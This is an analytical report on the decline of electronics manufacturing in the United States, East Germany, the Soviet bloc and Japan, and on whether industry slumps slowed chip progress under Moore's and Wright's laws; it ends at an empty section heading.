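Many economists and business groups blamed the loss of factory jobs on rising productivity. Houseman and colleagues quote a US Chamber of Commerce executive who said in 2013 that the jobs had gone "mostly to a country called 'productivity.'" Electronics seemed to be the best example, as output per worker rose rapidly while jobs declined.

Houseman and colleagues reply that most of this productivity growth came from better products, and making a faster chip doesn't take fewer people. Chip plants had also been highly automated for decades before the job losses, so a sudden wave of automation is an implausible cause. Houseman and colleagues cite a McKinsey Global Institute report that attributed all of the large net job losses in American computer and electronics manufacturing to offshoring. Houseman later made the same argument in the Upjohn Institute's *Is American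 Manufacturing in Decline?*, against a newspaper's claim that manufacturing had not collapsed, only automated.

Dollar output per job, which is not adjusted for quality, supports their view for the worst years. As factories lost business from 2000 to 2003, output and jobs fell by almost the same percentage, and output per job dipped slightly. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, by contrast, dollar output rose by almost a third while employment shrank.

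Automation is a more plausible explanation for the job losses after 2003. Dollar output per job rose by almost half between 2003 and 2024, while total output grew only 13%. Part of the rise in output per job probably came from the departure of PC assembly, which takes many workers for each dollar of value added. By October 2026, makers of navigational, medical and measuring instruments employed 422,200 people, more than chip and component makers and over four times as many as computer makers.

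Relocation to Asia, much of it through contract manufacturers, therefore best explains why the jobs lost in the crash did not return. Automation and a shift to more valuable products probably explain much of the slower decline that followed.

### Jobs after the CHIPS Act

Congress tried to reverse the relocation with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which offered $39 billion in direct incentives for chip manufacturing in the United States. In March 2024, White House economists wrote that semiconductor employment had grown by an average of 4.3% a year since 2021, to more than 203,000 in 2023. They attributed the growth to a hiring surge during the pandemic chip shortage and to the expected subsidies, and predicted that hiring would stay strong as new fabs opened.

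Instead, employment fell. The broader category of chips and components lost 0.5% of its jobs in 2024, and Sahota (2026), in *U.S. Electronics Manufacturing Sheds Nearly 20,000 Jobs Despite Billions in Spending*, reported a further loss of 17,400 between March 2025 and March 2026. That was 96% of the loss in all computer and electronics manufacturing, so the industry with the most government help was shrinking fastest. Total computer and electronics employment had averaged 1,056,500 in 2023. By February 2026 it was down to 987,800, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Computer and Electronic Product Manufacturing*. (The 2023 figure includes a small number of self-employed people, whom the monthly survey leaves out.)

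One reason is that, although companies had announced more than 140 American chip projects worth over $600 billion since 2020, many of the fabs will not produce anything until late in the decade. Until then, most of the work they create is in construction. Intel, one of the main recipients of subsidies, was also cutting its workforce. The rest of the electronics industry was stagnant too. Real output in computers and electronics grew less than 1% in total from 2022 to 2025, while hours worked fell almost 6%, according to the yearly changes in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Electronic Product Manufacturing*.

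New fabs may also need fewer workers. A researcher at the Washington Center for Equitable Growth told Sahota that rising productivity could point to investment in robots, but the evidence for robots in particular is thin. According to Census Bureau figures, chip and component makers raised their spending on robotics from $579 million in 2020 to $1.0 billion in 2022. Their total equipment spending more than doubled over the same period, to $30.3 billion, so the share spent on robots fell from about 4% to 3%. Chipmaking machines already do most of the work that people could do by hand.

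Computer and electronics employment began to rise again during 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put it at 1,001,000 for August, revised up from 998,500, and at 1,008,300 for October. The industry added 3,300 jobs in November, the largest gain of any manufacturing sector, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). Chip and component makers added about 3,000 of those jobs, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* (2026). That brought their employment to about 380,000. The industry as a whole had regained roughly a third of the jobs it had lost since 2023.

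The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production* index for chips and components rose 14.5% in the year to October 2026, while jobs rose 2%. Some of the hiring may reflect the subsidized fabs, but economists quoted in Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) credited data center construction with supporting factory jobs in general. In 2024, White House economists cited an industry estimate that chipmaking would add at least 25,000 technician jobs by 2030 and a similar number of engineering jobs. Even if all of these jobs appear, they will replace only about 6% of the 806,000 electronics jobs that the United States lost between 2000 and 2024.

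## National declines in Japan and the former Soviet bloc

The American decline was mainly a loss of factories, since American chip companies kept about half of world sales throughout. In the former Soviet bloc and Japan, the companies declined too. The Soviet-bloc industries collapsed within a few years of 1989 because they had depended on protected markets. Japan's electronics production fell by more than half after 2000, although its firms had been among the most competitive in the world.

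### East Germany's combines

East Germany organized its industry into combines, large state-owned groups of factories. In the late 1980s, about 120,000 people in several combines developed and made microelectronic components, according to Beer's *Branchenskizze* (2000). Robotron, the computer combine, had up to 70,000 employees, according to the DDR Museum's *Robotron* (2023).

By 1995 the whole East German electronics industry employed 30,200 people, not counting firms with fewer than 20 workers. That is 75% below the 120,000. The true fall was probably larger, because the 1995 figure also covers computers, measuring instruments, optical goods and watches. If none of Robotron's workers were among the 120,000, the industry started with about 190,000 jobs and lost 84% of them. Employment had recovered only to 34,200 by 1998, so this was a sustained decline.

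The fall in output is harder to measure. Beer's production index starts in 1995, after the collapse. Planners set East German prices before 1990, so even a complete record of the value of output would be a poor measure of what the goods were worth to buyers.

Much of East Germany's electronics output had gone to the Soviet Union. When the country became a market economy in 1990, most of its electronics turned out to be obsolete and too expensive, partly because the factories made so many different products. East Germany also adopted the West German mark that July, so its factories had to pay wages in a strong currency.

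Even East Germany's most advanced chips were years behind. A research center in Dresden developed a one-megabit memory chip, a state prestige project, according to Heimpold (2017), in *Im Fokus*. But Japanese firms were already selling such chips in bulk by 1988. In August 1989 the East German leader, Erich Honecker, received a new processor that engineers had copied from an American chip used in the MicroVAX computer, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *VEB Mikroelektronik Erfurt*. The original had been on sale since 1985. Copying saved research costs but guaranteed a delay of several years. That delay mattered little until customers could buy the originals.

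Attempts to sell the combines whole mostly failed. The government's privatization agency could not find a buyer for the four chip plants as a group, partly because the plants' home states wanted different things. Robotron's last director split it into separate businesses to gain bargaining power with Western computer companies. As many as 25 of these companies were thought to be interested at one time, according to Tech Monitor. Some former employees later distributed Nokia equipment.

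The skills lasted better than the companies. The Dresden center shrank from about 3,000 employees in mid-1990 to about 450 by the late 1990s, but by then its former staff had founded some 40 companies, which together employed about 1,400 people. The state of Saxony effectively owned the center until the end of 1998, and its restructuring took about 320 million marks in public aid. The center gave up manufacturing in 2007 and became a design company, with about 400 employees when an American firm bought it in 2015.

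Foreign and West German investors built new fabs nearby. Subsidies and experienced workers attracted Siemens and the American chipmaker AMD, which had invested 4.7 billion marks in Dresden by the end of 1999. Production in East German electronics rose 85% from 1995 to 1998, while employment rose 13%. About 65,000 people now work in Saxony's high-tech industry, nearly as many as once worked for Robotron, according to The Local. The region's recovery took decades and relied on new factories making different products.

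### Zelenograd and Bulgaria

Zelenograd, a town near Moscow, was the center of the Soviet chip industry. *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics* (Malashevich and Malashevich, 2011) reports that the town's first products matched world standards but that it later fell behind. The town depended on military orders until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

By 1996 Kvant, a Russian electronics plant, had 210 workers, a tenth as many as a decade earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Capitalist Spirit Sweeps Russia's Silicon Valley*. They assembled 10,000 personal computers a month for IBM. Two chipmakers, Mikron and Angstrem, survived by exporting. Mikron sold 80% of its chips abroad and Angstrem 70%, mostly to Southeast Asia, because few Russian factories made the small appliances that used them.

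One investor told the newspaper that Russia's engineers and its market of 150 million people gave the industry "explosive potential." But in 2011 the whole Russian chip market, including imports, was worth $1.2 billion, or 0.4% of the world total, according to The Moscow Times (2011). Angstrem made a net loss in 2025 on revenue of 4.1 billion rubles (about $56 million), less than 0.01% of world chip sales, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse* (2026). Recent Western sanctions have hurt the industry, but it was tiny before most of them were imposed.

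Bulgaria had specialized in electronics more than any other country in the bloc. At its height the industry employed 215,000 people, in a country of fewer than nine million, and made 47% of the bloc's electronics exports, according to the Computer History Museum's *Cold War Computing* (2025). The government had chosen electronics in the 1960s, when the country was short of raw materials and deep in debt. Logic quotes its leader, Todor Zhivkov, as saying, "We couldn't industrialize with tomatoes and eggs." Bulgaria licensed a computer design from Fujitsu of Japan and reverse-engineered many other products. It earned the most from memory devices, which the Soviet military bought in large quantities at high prices.

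These factories were small by world standards. Production of Bulgaria's Pravetz computers peaked at 60,000 a year, short of the 100,000 target, according to 3 Seas Europe's *How One Musician Created Bulgaria's First Computer*. Kvant's 210 workers were assembling twice as many in 1996, though from parts that others had made.

Bulgaria's total exports fell from $12 billion in 1989 to $3.6 billion a few years later, as it lost its markets in the former Soviet Union, according to AGBU's *The Bulgarian Landscape*. The country's computer industry disappeared, and many scientists and engineers emigrated. Some electronics manufacturing has returned under foreign ownership. In 2015, Bulgaria's leading component makers included plants owned by Germany's Festo and Belgium's Melexis, according to SeeNews' *Manufacture of computer electronic and optical products*.

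Soviet-bloc producers lost their protected customers and military orders around the time better imports arrived, so the effects are hard to separate. The loss of guaranteed customers probably mattered most. Mikron and Angstrem kept running because they found foreign buyers for simple, cheap chips, while Bulgaria's computer makers had few other buyers at the prices the Soviet military had paid. Better imports then made the losses permanent. The general economic collapse also contributed. By the end of 1992, only half of East Germans still worked for the company that had employed them before 1989, according to Eurozine's *Sudden entrepreneurs*.

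These cases are a weak guide to the future of today's leading chipmakers, which sell the best products to customers in many countries. They are more relevant to firms that depend on subsidies or a single government buyer.

### Japan's production since 2000

Japan's decline was slower. The table uses government statistics that JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association, published in *December 2000 Production by the Japanese Electronics Industry* and its successors for December 2013 and December 2025. The figures cover factories in Japan and are in trillions of yen, not adjusted for inflation.

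| Product | 2000 | 2013 | 2025 | Change, 2000–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 2.20 | 0.82 | 0.42 | −81% |
| Communications equipment | 4.27 | 1.34 | 0.75 | −82% |
| Computers | 5.62 | 1.20 | 1.15 | −80% |
| Electronic components | 4.02 | 2.31 | 3.40 | −16% |
| Integrated circuits | 4.62 | 1.94 | 2.98 | −35% |
| Liquid crystal displays | 1.45 | 1.51 | 0.41 | −72% |
| All electronics, including other products | 26.20 | 11.35 | 11.76 | −55% |

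Measured in yen, the fall in Japan's electronics production is one of the clearest sustained declines in the history of electronics. Finished equipment, such as computers, phones and televisions, accounts for almost three-quarters of the fall in total production since 2000. Chips account for only about 11%, although they get most of the attention. Makers of basic components, such as capacitors and connectors, nearly maintained their production.

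The decline began with the crash of 2001. Production fell an estimated 15.3% that year, a record, to 22.16 trillion yen, according to The Japan Times (2002). JEITA's chairman, Yoichi Morishita, blamed the worldwide slump, but he also said that Japanese companies were paying contract manufacturers to make more of their products abroad. The association treated the fall mainly as a slump and forecast a small recovery in 2002, to 22.32 trillion yen, but the shift to foreign factories lasted. By 2013, production was only about half of the 2002 forecast.

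Integrated circuit production rose 54% between 2013 and 2025, but most or all of this recovery may be due to the weaker yen. A dollar cost about 98 yen on average in 2013 and 150 yen in 2025:

1.94 trillion ÷ 98 = $19.8 billion

2.98 trillion ÷ 150 = $19.9 billion

In dollars, Japan's integrated circuit production did not grow, while world chip sales rose 2.6-fold. Japan's total electronics production fell by about a third in dollars over the same years. The yen figures better indicate what the industry can pay in wages, but the dollar figures matter more for buying equipment and competing for customers, because chipmakers do both in a world market.

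Real output probably did better. Between 2000 and 2013, the value of Japan's integrated circuit production fell to 42% of its old level. For real output to have stayed level, prices for chips of the same quality would have had to fall by 6.4% a year:

0.936¹³ = 0.42

Even the lowest of the alternative estimates has the prices of Intel's processors falling 14% a year. Japanese fabs increasingly made older types of chips, whose prices fall more slowly, but the fabs' real output most likely still grew, as it did in the United States. This suggests that a country can supply more computing hardware every year while its chip industry shrinks as a business.

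### Market share and jobs

Japanese firms' share of world chip sales fell from about 50% in 1988 to 10% in 2019. It is now below 10%, according to Suzuki (2025), in *The Japanese Semiconductor Renaissance*. Much of the loss came early, since the share was already down to 29% in 1997. Yet multiplying these shares by world sales gives almost the same amount for 1997 and 2019:

0.29 × $137 billion = $40 billion

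0.10 × $412 billion = $41 billion

These totals are rough because researchers count market shares differently, and sales were probably higher in the boom of 2000. But they suggest that Japanese chip companies' sales stagnated for two decades while the rest of the world industry grew, which is less dramatic than the fall in their market share from half to a tenth.

The number of jobs lost in Japanese electronics is uncertain. If employment had stayed at its 2000 level, the value of output per worker would have more than halved by 2013. Few companies could have afforded that for long, so employment almost certainly went into sustained decline as well. Large Japanese companies traditionally kept workers until retirement, which probably made job losses slower than in the United States. *Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025) reports that some engineers left for companies in Taiwan,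 Korea and China.

### The trade agreement, the yen and Asian rivals

The timing suggests that the 1986 semiconductor agreement with the United States was not the main cause of Japan's decline, though many people blame it. Japan's market share peaked two years after the agreement, which at first raised Japanese memory makers' profits. Japan's integrated circuit production grew 24% in 2000 and fell only afterward. The agreement did more harm indirectly, by helping Korean firms enter the memory market. Suzuki calls the agreement one trigger of the decline and considers the structure of Japan's industry the main cause.

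The rise of the yen after 1985 made Japanese factories more expensive compared with foreign ones, and probably encouraged companies to move the assembly of televisions and other equipment abroad. Although the yen has been much weaker in recent years, computer production in 2025 was still slightly lower than in 2013, and production of communications equipment was 44% lower. This suggests that an expensive yen was not the main obstacle to production in Japan. It could still have caused the original move, because once suppliers and skilled workers have gone, a cheaper currency may not be enough to bring production back.

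Competition from Korea best explains Japan's decline in memory chips, since Samsung kept expanding during gluts when weaker firms could not. Elpida, Japan's last major DRAM maker, went bankrupt, and the American firm Micron bought it.

Suzuki argues that Japan's large electronics groups were an advantage in the slumps of the 1980s but later became a weakness. Chips were one division among many at companies such as Hitachi and Toshiba, and even these companies struggled to pay for the growing investment that chips required. Several groups kept their own factories, so none made chips on a large enough scale to compete on cost. The government tried to pool their efforts in "all Japan" projects, but the companies kept their best engineers out of ventures with rivals. By the time mergers produced large national companies, such as Renesas, it was too late to reverse the decline.

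### The shift to design firms and foundries

Japan was also slow to adopt the split between design companies and foundries. A foundry such as TSMC combines orders from many customers, so it can fill a large fab and spend the profits on the next one. A Japanese group that made chips mainly for itself had to pay for the whole fab out of its own sales.

Suppose a modern fab costs $10 billion and can make 100 million chips over its life. A foundry that runs it at full capacity spends $100 per chip on the building and machines. A company that needs only 40 million chips spends $250 each, unless it finds outside customers for the remaining capacity.

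Negrine and colleagues add that Japan had few start-ups and that its engineers rarely changed employers. Both would have made it harder to build small design companies like those that revived the American industry. By the early 2000s, Japanese firms had lost their lead in technology and mostly made older types of chips.

This explanation works better for logic chips than for memory, where foundries never took over. Samsung came to lead the memory market while designing and manufacturing its own chips inside a large electronics group, so the integrated model did not by itself cause failure. Japan's combination of integrated firms and divided production did more damage, because each firm had to bear the cost of a full range of factories with too few sales to support them.

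### Did Japan fall behind in software?

Arora, Branstetter and Drev propose in *Going Soft* that innovation in electronics hardware increasingly required software skills, which were scarcer in Japan. Phones and printers need software to work, and engineers use software to design chips. If they are right, Japanese companies should have fallen furthest behind in the products that depended most on software.

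Arora and colleagues tested this with American patents granted from 1983 to 2004, which Japanese companies also sought in large numbers. Inventors have to cite the earlier patents their inventions build on, so a hardware patent that cites software patents is a sign that the invention relied on software. After adjusting for the growing number of software patents available to cite, they found that an information technology patent granted in 2003 was almost 3.2 times more likely to cite a software patent than one granted in 1990. Inventors in Japan cited software much less often than those elsewhere.

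They then compared 133 American and 77 Japanese companies, using a regression of roughly this form:

log(patents) = a × log(research spending) + b × (Japanese firm) + effects of sector and period

The coefficient *b* compares the number of patents obtained by Japanese and American companies that spent the same amount on research. The Japanese companies obtained about 70% more patents from 1983 to 1988, but about 20% fewer from 2000 to 2004.

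The differences between sectors matter more for the theory than this average. The table shows software patents as a share of each group's patents. The figures come from the 2010 version of Arora, Branstetter and Drev's *Going Soft*, which covers 1983 to 1999.

| Sector | American firms | Japanese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Semiconductors | 18.2% | 2.3% |
| Computers and other IT hardware | 28.2% | 6.6% |

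In semiconductors and IT hardware, Japanese companies went from ahead of American ones to behind. In electronics, which used the least software, they started behind and were catching up. A cause that affected all sectors equally, such as a strong yen or the end of Japan's stock and property bubble in 1990, can't easily explain this pattern. Arora and colleagues point out that a strong yen should have hurt electronics most, because more of that sector's products were standard goods that compete on price.

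In a second test, Arora and colleagues compared each company's stock market value with the cost of replacing its assets to estimate how much investors valued its past research. In the mid-to-late 1990s, investors began to place a clearly positive value on American companies' research but not on Japanese companies' research. When the regression included each company's use of software, the gap disappeared and in some periods reversed.

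The results were also similar when Arora and colleagues left out American companies that went public after the browser maker Netscape did in 1995, which suggests that the venture capital boom was not responsible. Nor did the results change much when they excluded university patents, owners of major technical standards, or NEC, whose dominance of Japan's PC market ended in the 1990s.

One objection is that patents reflect legal strategy as well as invention. American companies patented more aggressively after courts strengthened patent rights in the 1980s, and software became easier to patent. But the results were similar when Arora and colleagues excluded software patents or gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. The stock market test also partly addresses the objection, because it does not use patents to measure success.

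The reason for the weakness in software is less certain, but it may have been a shortage of engineers. In 1995 about 68% more new computer specialists entered the workforce in the United States than in Japan. By 2001 nearly three times as many did, largely because of temporary visas for skilled foreigners. Software made up 6% of the patents the Japanese companies' inventors produced in Japan, but 33% of those they produced in the United States. This fits a shortage at home, since the same companies did much more software research where engineers were easier to hire. Managers may also have underestimated software, but that alone would not explain why their American laboratories did so much of it.

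JEITA's production figures partly support the theory. Production of computers and communications equipment fell by about 80% between 2000 and 2025, while that of basic components, which need little software, fell by only 16%. But production of consumer electronics fell just as far as that of computers, even though Japanese electronics companies had been improving their research performance relative to American ones. Moving production abroad explains this better, because a company can keep inventing in Japan while it manufactures somewhere cheaper. The theory also can't explain why Japan lost the DRAM market to Korea, whose firms competed mainly on investment and cost.

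The causes of Japan's decline differed by product. Korean investment best explains the loss of its position in memory chips, while foundries and Japan's weakness in software better explain the trouble in logic chips and computers. Most of the fall in production was in finished equipment, probably mainly because assembly moved to cheaper countries. Japan remains strong in chipmaking machines and materials, so even its decline in semiconductors was not a general loss of technical ability.

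### Kumamoto and Rapidus

Chip shortages during the pandemic stopped production of cars, water heaters and contactless bank cards in Japan and persuaded the government to spend heavily on chips. It budgeted about 3.9 trillion yen over three fiscal years, according to the trade ministry's *Outline of Semiconductor Revitalization Strategy in Japan* (2024). That is more than the value of all the integrated circuits made in Japan in 2025.

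The safer of the two main projects is in Kumamoto, in southern Japan. TSMC set up a company there called JASM with Sony and the car parts maker Denso, and Toyota joined later. The government offered up to 476 billion yen for JASM's first fab and up to 732 billion for a second. The first fab began mass production at the end of 2024. It makes older types of logic chips, mainly for cars and industrial equipment, and JASM's owners include some of its likely customers.

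The ministry cited an estimate that the first fab would employ 1,700 people and create about 10,700 jobs in total, including those at suppliers and other local businesses. The maximum subsidy comes to about 280 million yen, or almost $2 million, per job at the fab itself. The government mainly wants a secure supply of chips, but these figures show that a new fab replaces few of the jobs lost when equipment assembly moved abroad.

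Rapidus, a new company on the northern island of Hokkaido, is far more ambitious. It plans to mass-produce 2-nanometer chips in 2027. "2-nanometer" refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, and newer generations have smaller numbers. When the project began, Japan's most advanced logic fabs made 40-nanometer chips, so Rapidus is trying to skip several generations. It is using technology from IBM and the Belgian research institute IMEC.

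Private investors have been cautious about Rapidus. By early 2025 the government had committed 920 billion yen to the company, while its eight founding shareholders had invested only 7.3 billion yen. A group of banks planned to add 25 billion yen. Negrine and colleagues reported that public support had passed $11 billion by December 2025. They still saw a shortage of engineers, high utility costs and no committed large customers.

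Rapidus's hardest problem may be finding customers. A foundry needs large orders to pay for its fab, but chip designers are reluctant to give important orders to a manufacturer that has never produced in volume. TSMC's Kumamoto project is much less risky because TSMC already has customers. Rapidus hopes to avoid competing directly with TSMC by making specialized AI chips quickly and in smaller numbers, but it still has to show that enough customers will pay extra for speed. It plans to begin mass production in 2027.

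Japan's integrated circuit production rose 10.4% in yen in 2025, the new Kumamoto fab's first full year of production. JEITA's totals do not show how much the fab contributed. At that growth rate, Japan's production would pass its 2000 level in 2030.

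## Did computing progress slow when the industry shrank?

Computing kept improving while Japan's chipmakers lost their lead, because American, Korean and Taiwanese firms were still growing. New generations of chips also arrived on schedule during the slumps of 1985, 2001 and 2009, when sales fell worldwide. The two clearest slowdowns began when chip sales were at or near record levels, after engineers had run into physical limits. Processor speeds rose more slowly from about 2004, and new generations of chips took longer to arrive after 2014.

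### New chip generations

Each new generation of manufacturing technology shrinks the smallest feature on a chip by about 30%, so a transistor needs only half the area:

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2021) finds that a new generation of chip technology arrived roughly every three years from the 1970s to the mid-1990s, and every two years from then until 2014.

After the slump of 1985, the industry still introduced a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years, but the slump caused Intel to lose its lead. Intel had developed its best manufacturing methods on DRAM, which it gave up that year. Intel was two years behind the DRAM makers in 1989 and three years behind in 1991, according to Flamm's comparison of launch dates. It caught up in 1997 by introducing a new generation every two years while other firms took three.

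The rest of the industry then sped up too. Flamm credits a technology plan that SEMATECH sponsored in the early 1990s, which helped chipmakers and their suppliers get everything needed for a new generation of chips ready at the same time. Chipmakers had founded SEMATECH because they feared American decline, so the slump of 1985 may have indirectly sped up progress a decade later.

Intel's launch dates cover the next two big slumps. The cost figures are Intel's own, published in 2015.

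| Year Intel first shipped | Generation (nanometers) | Cost per transistor (2002 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 | 1.00 |
| 2004 | 90 | 0.68 |
| 2006 | 65 | 0.47 |
| 2008 | 45 | 0.34 |
| 2010 | 32 | 0.24 |
| 2012 | 22 | 0.18 |
| 2014 | 14 | 0.11 |

The 130-nanometer generation arrived when world chip sales were barely above their lowest point. At about the same time, chipmakers began moving to 300-millimeter wafers, which was costly but made each square inch of silicon cheaper to process. The launches of 2008 and 2010 came before and after the worst months of the financial crisis.

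The cost figures are weaker evidence than the dates. According to Intel, the silicon area per transistor shrank by 38% at every step from 130 to 22 nanometers. Flamm finds such regularity puzzling and suspects that Intel reported a long-run trend instead of measurements. If so, the figures would not show any effect of a slump.

Intel stayed on schedule for six years after 2002 and for five years after 2009, which suggests that the slumps also did not delay the generations then in development. Intel fell behind only after 2014. When Flamm was writing, it did not expect its 10-nanometer processors before late 2019, five years after the previous generation. The graphics chip companies Nvidia and AMD had already used one generation from 2011 to 2016 and skipped the next, because it no longer made transistors much cheaper. Lost revenue is an unlikely cause of these delays, since world chip sales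 had been above their pre-crisis peak since 2010.

### Physical limits on processor speed

Flamm also measured how quickly Intel's desktop processors improved on standard test programs. The integer tests include compiling programs and compressing video, and the floating-point tests include weather prediction and physics simulations.

| Period | Version of the tests | Integer, growth per year | Floating point, growth per year |
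|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 1995 | 58% | 64% |
| 2000–2004 | 2000 | 33% | 34% |
| 2005–2007 | 2000 | 32% | 34% |
| 2005–2012 | 2006 | 17% | 25% |
| 2013–2016 | 2006 | 17% | 24% |

The rate of processor improvement fell from 58% to 33% around the crash of 2001, so this is the slowdown most likely to have been caused by lost revenue. But the rate did not pick up again even after chip sales passed their old peak in 2004. The slump of 2009 had no visible effect, since processors improved no faster in 2013–16 than in the period that included the slump.

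Heat stalled clock speeds around 2004, and it explains the later slowdown better than the industry's contraction does. Until then, smaller transistors also switched faster and used less power, so each new generation of chips ran unmodified software faster. Then power use stopped falling in step with transistor size, and chipmakers began adding cores instead.

Extra cores help only when a program can divide its work among them. Suppose a tenth of a program has to run in sequence. With 16 cores, the remaining nine-tenths takes a sixteenth of its original time, so the whole program runs about 6.4 times faster:

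1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 16) = 6.4

Even with unlimited cores, it could never run more than ten times faster.

The size of the slowdown is less certain than its cause. The testing organization changed its test programs in 2000 and 2006, and the two rows that start in 2005 show very different rates. Some of the apparent slowdown after 2004 may therefore come from the new tests.

### Memory and processor prices

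Price-performance is the computing power a buyer gets per dollar. For memory, the fall in price per bit is a simple measure of it. The table gives average yearly price changes from Flamm, based on an index of world DRAM prices through 1999 and on the Bank of Korea's DRAM export prices after that. The two price series agree closely for the late 1990s.

| Period | DRAM price change per year |
|---|---|
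| 1974–1980 | −46% |
| 1980–1985 | −43% |
| 1985–1990 | −25% |
| 1990–1995 | −17% |
| 1995–1999 | −46% |
| 1999–2005 | −29% |
| 2005–2011 | −38% |
| 2011–2016 | +2% |

DRAM prices fell much more slowly in the decade after the 1985 slump. Flamm attributes this to the trade disputes, which raised prices around the world. A new generation with four times as many bits per chip still arrived every three years, so the technology was advancing while buyers got less of the benefit. In the glut of 1996 to 1998, prices fell faster than advances in the technology alone could explain.

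DRAM prices stopped falling after 2011, even though the industry had no deep slump. Micron told investors that limits on how far memory cells could shrink were slowing its progress. By then three companies made most of the world's DRAM, so weaker competition may also have kept prices up.

Processor prices also give little sign that the 2001 crash slowed progress. Between 2000 and 2004, the official index and every alternative calculated by Byrne and colleagues fell by at least 40% a year. The official index later fell much more slowly, by 11% a year from 2007 to 2011 and 3% a year from 2011 to 2015. The first slowdown coincides with the financial crisis, but price declines kept slowing after revenue recovered in 2010.

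Flamm, unlike Byrne and colleagues, thinks this later slowdown was real. The index Byrne and colleagues prefer is based on processors' test scores. Flamm argues that these scores leave out features, such as on-chip memory and power use, that affect a chip's production cost and what buyers will pay for it, and concludes that the index's steady decline is most likely an artifact of these omissions. Slumps don't play a large role in either account, because the disputed slowdown lasted through several years of record sales.

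A price index for foundry-made wafers, which Flamm reproduces, shows a similar pattern. Quality-adjusted prices fell about 12% in 2008, 8.5% in 2009 and 8% in 2010. Demand was booming in 2010, so the slump doesn't explain the slower decline well.

### Research and factory spending

Chipmakers have usually protected research during slumps and cut factory spending instead. US investment in semiconductor and component research rose from $14.2 billion in 2000 to $16.5 billion in 2001, even though world chip sales fell by about a third, according to DBnomics. Research investment fell 9% to $14.9 billion in 2002, then reached a new high in 2004. It fell about 6% in 2009 and set another record in 2010.

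Capital spending fell much more sharply. It fell 29% worldwide in 2001, to $44.4 billion, according to Gartner Dataquest figures reported by Villeneuve. The part spent on chipmaking equipment fell 37%, from $39.9 billion to $25.2 billion.

IC Insights counted six periods between 1985 and 2013 in which world capital spending fell by at least 10% a year. The table compares US research investment in the last year of each period with investment in the year before the cuts began, using DBnomics figures in current dollars.

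| Capital spending cuts | Change in US research investment |
|---|---|
| 1985–86 | +43% |
| 1992 | +8% |
| 1997–98 | +34% |
| 2001–02 | +5% |
| 2008–09 | +12% |
| 2012–13 | +26% |

Research investment was higher at the end of every period than before it. This comparison is rough, because the research figures cover only the United States and include other components, but the increase helps explain why new generations of chips kept arriving. A chipmaker can postpone a fab until demand returns, but if it postpones its next generation of chips, its competitors may have better ones by then. Cuts in capital spending mainly limit how many advanced chips the industry can make in the next few years.

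From the 1980s until 2010, capital spending rebounded by at least 45% two years after each cut. According to IC Insights, the rebound took that long because most chipmakers waited for four to six good quarters before raising their spending sharply. The pattern broke after 2012–13, and spending fell 1% in 2015 and rose only 4% in 2016. It jumped 41% in 2017, but IC Insights took the weaker swings as a sign that the industry was maturing.

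The 2023 slump fits this calmer pattern. IC Insights' *2023 Semi Capex Forecast Sees Largest Decline Since 2008-09* (2022) predicted a 19% cut in capital spending, citing weak memory demand and American sanctions on Chinese chipmakers. The actual cut was only 5.6%, according to Gartner's *Forecast Analysis* (2024). *Semiconductor capex to jump 20 percent in 2026* (van Gerven, 2026) estimates that spending rose just 7% in 2025, to $166 billion.

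The longest stall in US research investment came outside the major slumps. Investment was $34.6 billion in 2014 and stayed below that level for four years, while new chip generations took longer to arrive. Companies may have spent less because shrinking transistors further promised smaller gains, or progress may have slowed partly because they spent less. World chip sales reached a record in 2018, so companies were not short of revenue. This stall is a better warning for forecasters than the brief dips of 2002 and 2009, because it shows that research investment can stagnate even when sales are growing.

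### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasters use two simple rules to describe falling costs, and the rules differ on whether a slump slows progress. Moore's law, when applied to cost, holds that cost falls by a steady percentage each year, so a slump makes no difference. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a steady percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles, a pattern Theodore Wright observed in aircraft production in 1936. Under this rule, a slump slows progress because firms make fewer units and the total takes longer to double.

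When output grows steadily, the two rules are almost impossible to tell apart. Suppose output grows 15% a year, and cost falls 20% with each doubling of total output. After many years of steady growth, total output also grows 15% a year, so it doubles about every five years. A 20% fall every five years is the same as a 4.4% fall every year:

0.956⁵ = 0.80

The same data would therefore support either rule. They separate only when growth changes. Let output in the last normal year equal 1. All output up to that point is then:

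1 + 1/1.15 + 1/1.15² + … = 7.67

Another normal year would add 1.15 units, or 15%. If output instead fell by 32%, as dollar sales did in 2001, the year would add 0.68:

0.68 ÷ 7.67 = 8.9%

Wright's law counts doublings, so the right comparison uses logarithms:

log(1.089) ÷ log(1.15) = 0.61

Cost would fall by 2.7% instead of the usual 4.4%, or about 60% as much. This ratio is the same however much cost falls with each doubling.

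A one-year slump followed by a full recovery would have little lasting effect. If output stayed at the lower level for ten years, each year would add a smaller percentage to cumulative output than the year before.

| Year at the lower level | Growth in total output | Share of the usual cost decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9% | 61% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 34% |

Under Wright's law, cost would fall by 18% over the decade, compared with 36% under Moore's law. If output instead stayed flat at its old peak, cost would fall by 24%. Even a long decline in output would therefore only slow progress under Wright's law.

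A fall in output slows cost declines more for fast-growing products, because recent output makes up more of their cumulative total. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses data in which DRAM output grew about 87% a year and cost fell about 38% with each doubling of cumulative output. For a product like that, a 32% fall in annual output would cut the yearly cost decline from 35% to 17%.

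But dollar sales are the wrong input for this calculation. DRAM makers were still accumulating experience quickly, measured in bits, even as their dollar sales collapsed after 1995. In 2001 the chip industry did produce less, measured in wafer area. Wright's law doesn't specify which unit to use for measuring experience, so a forecaster who uses it has to choose one.

### Testing the two rules

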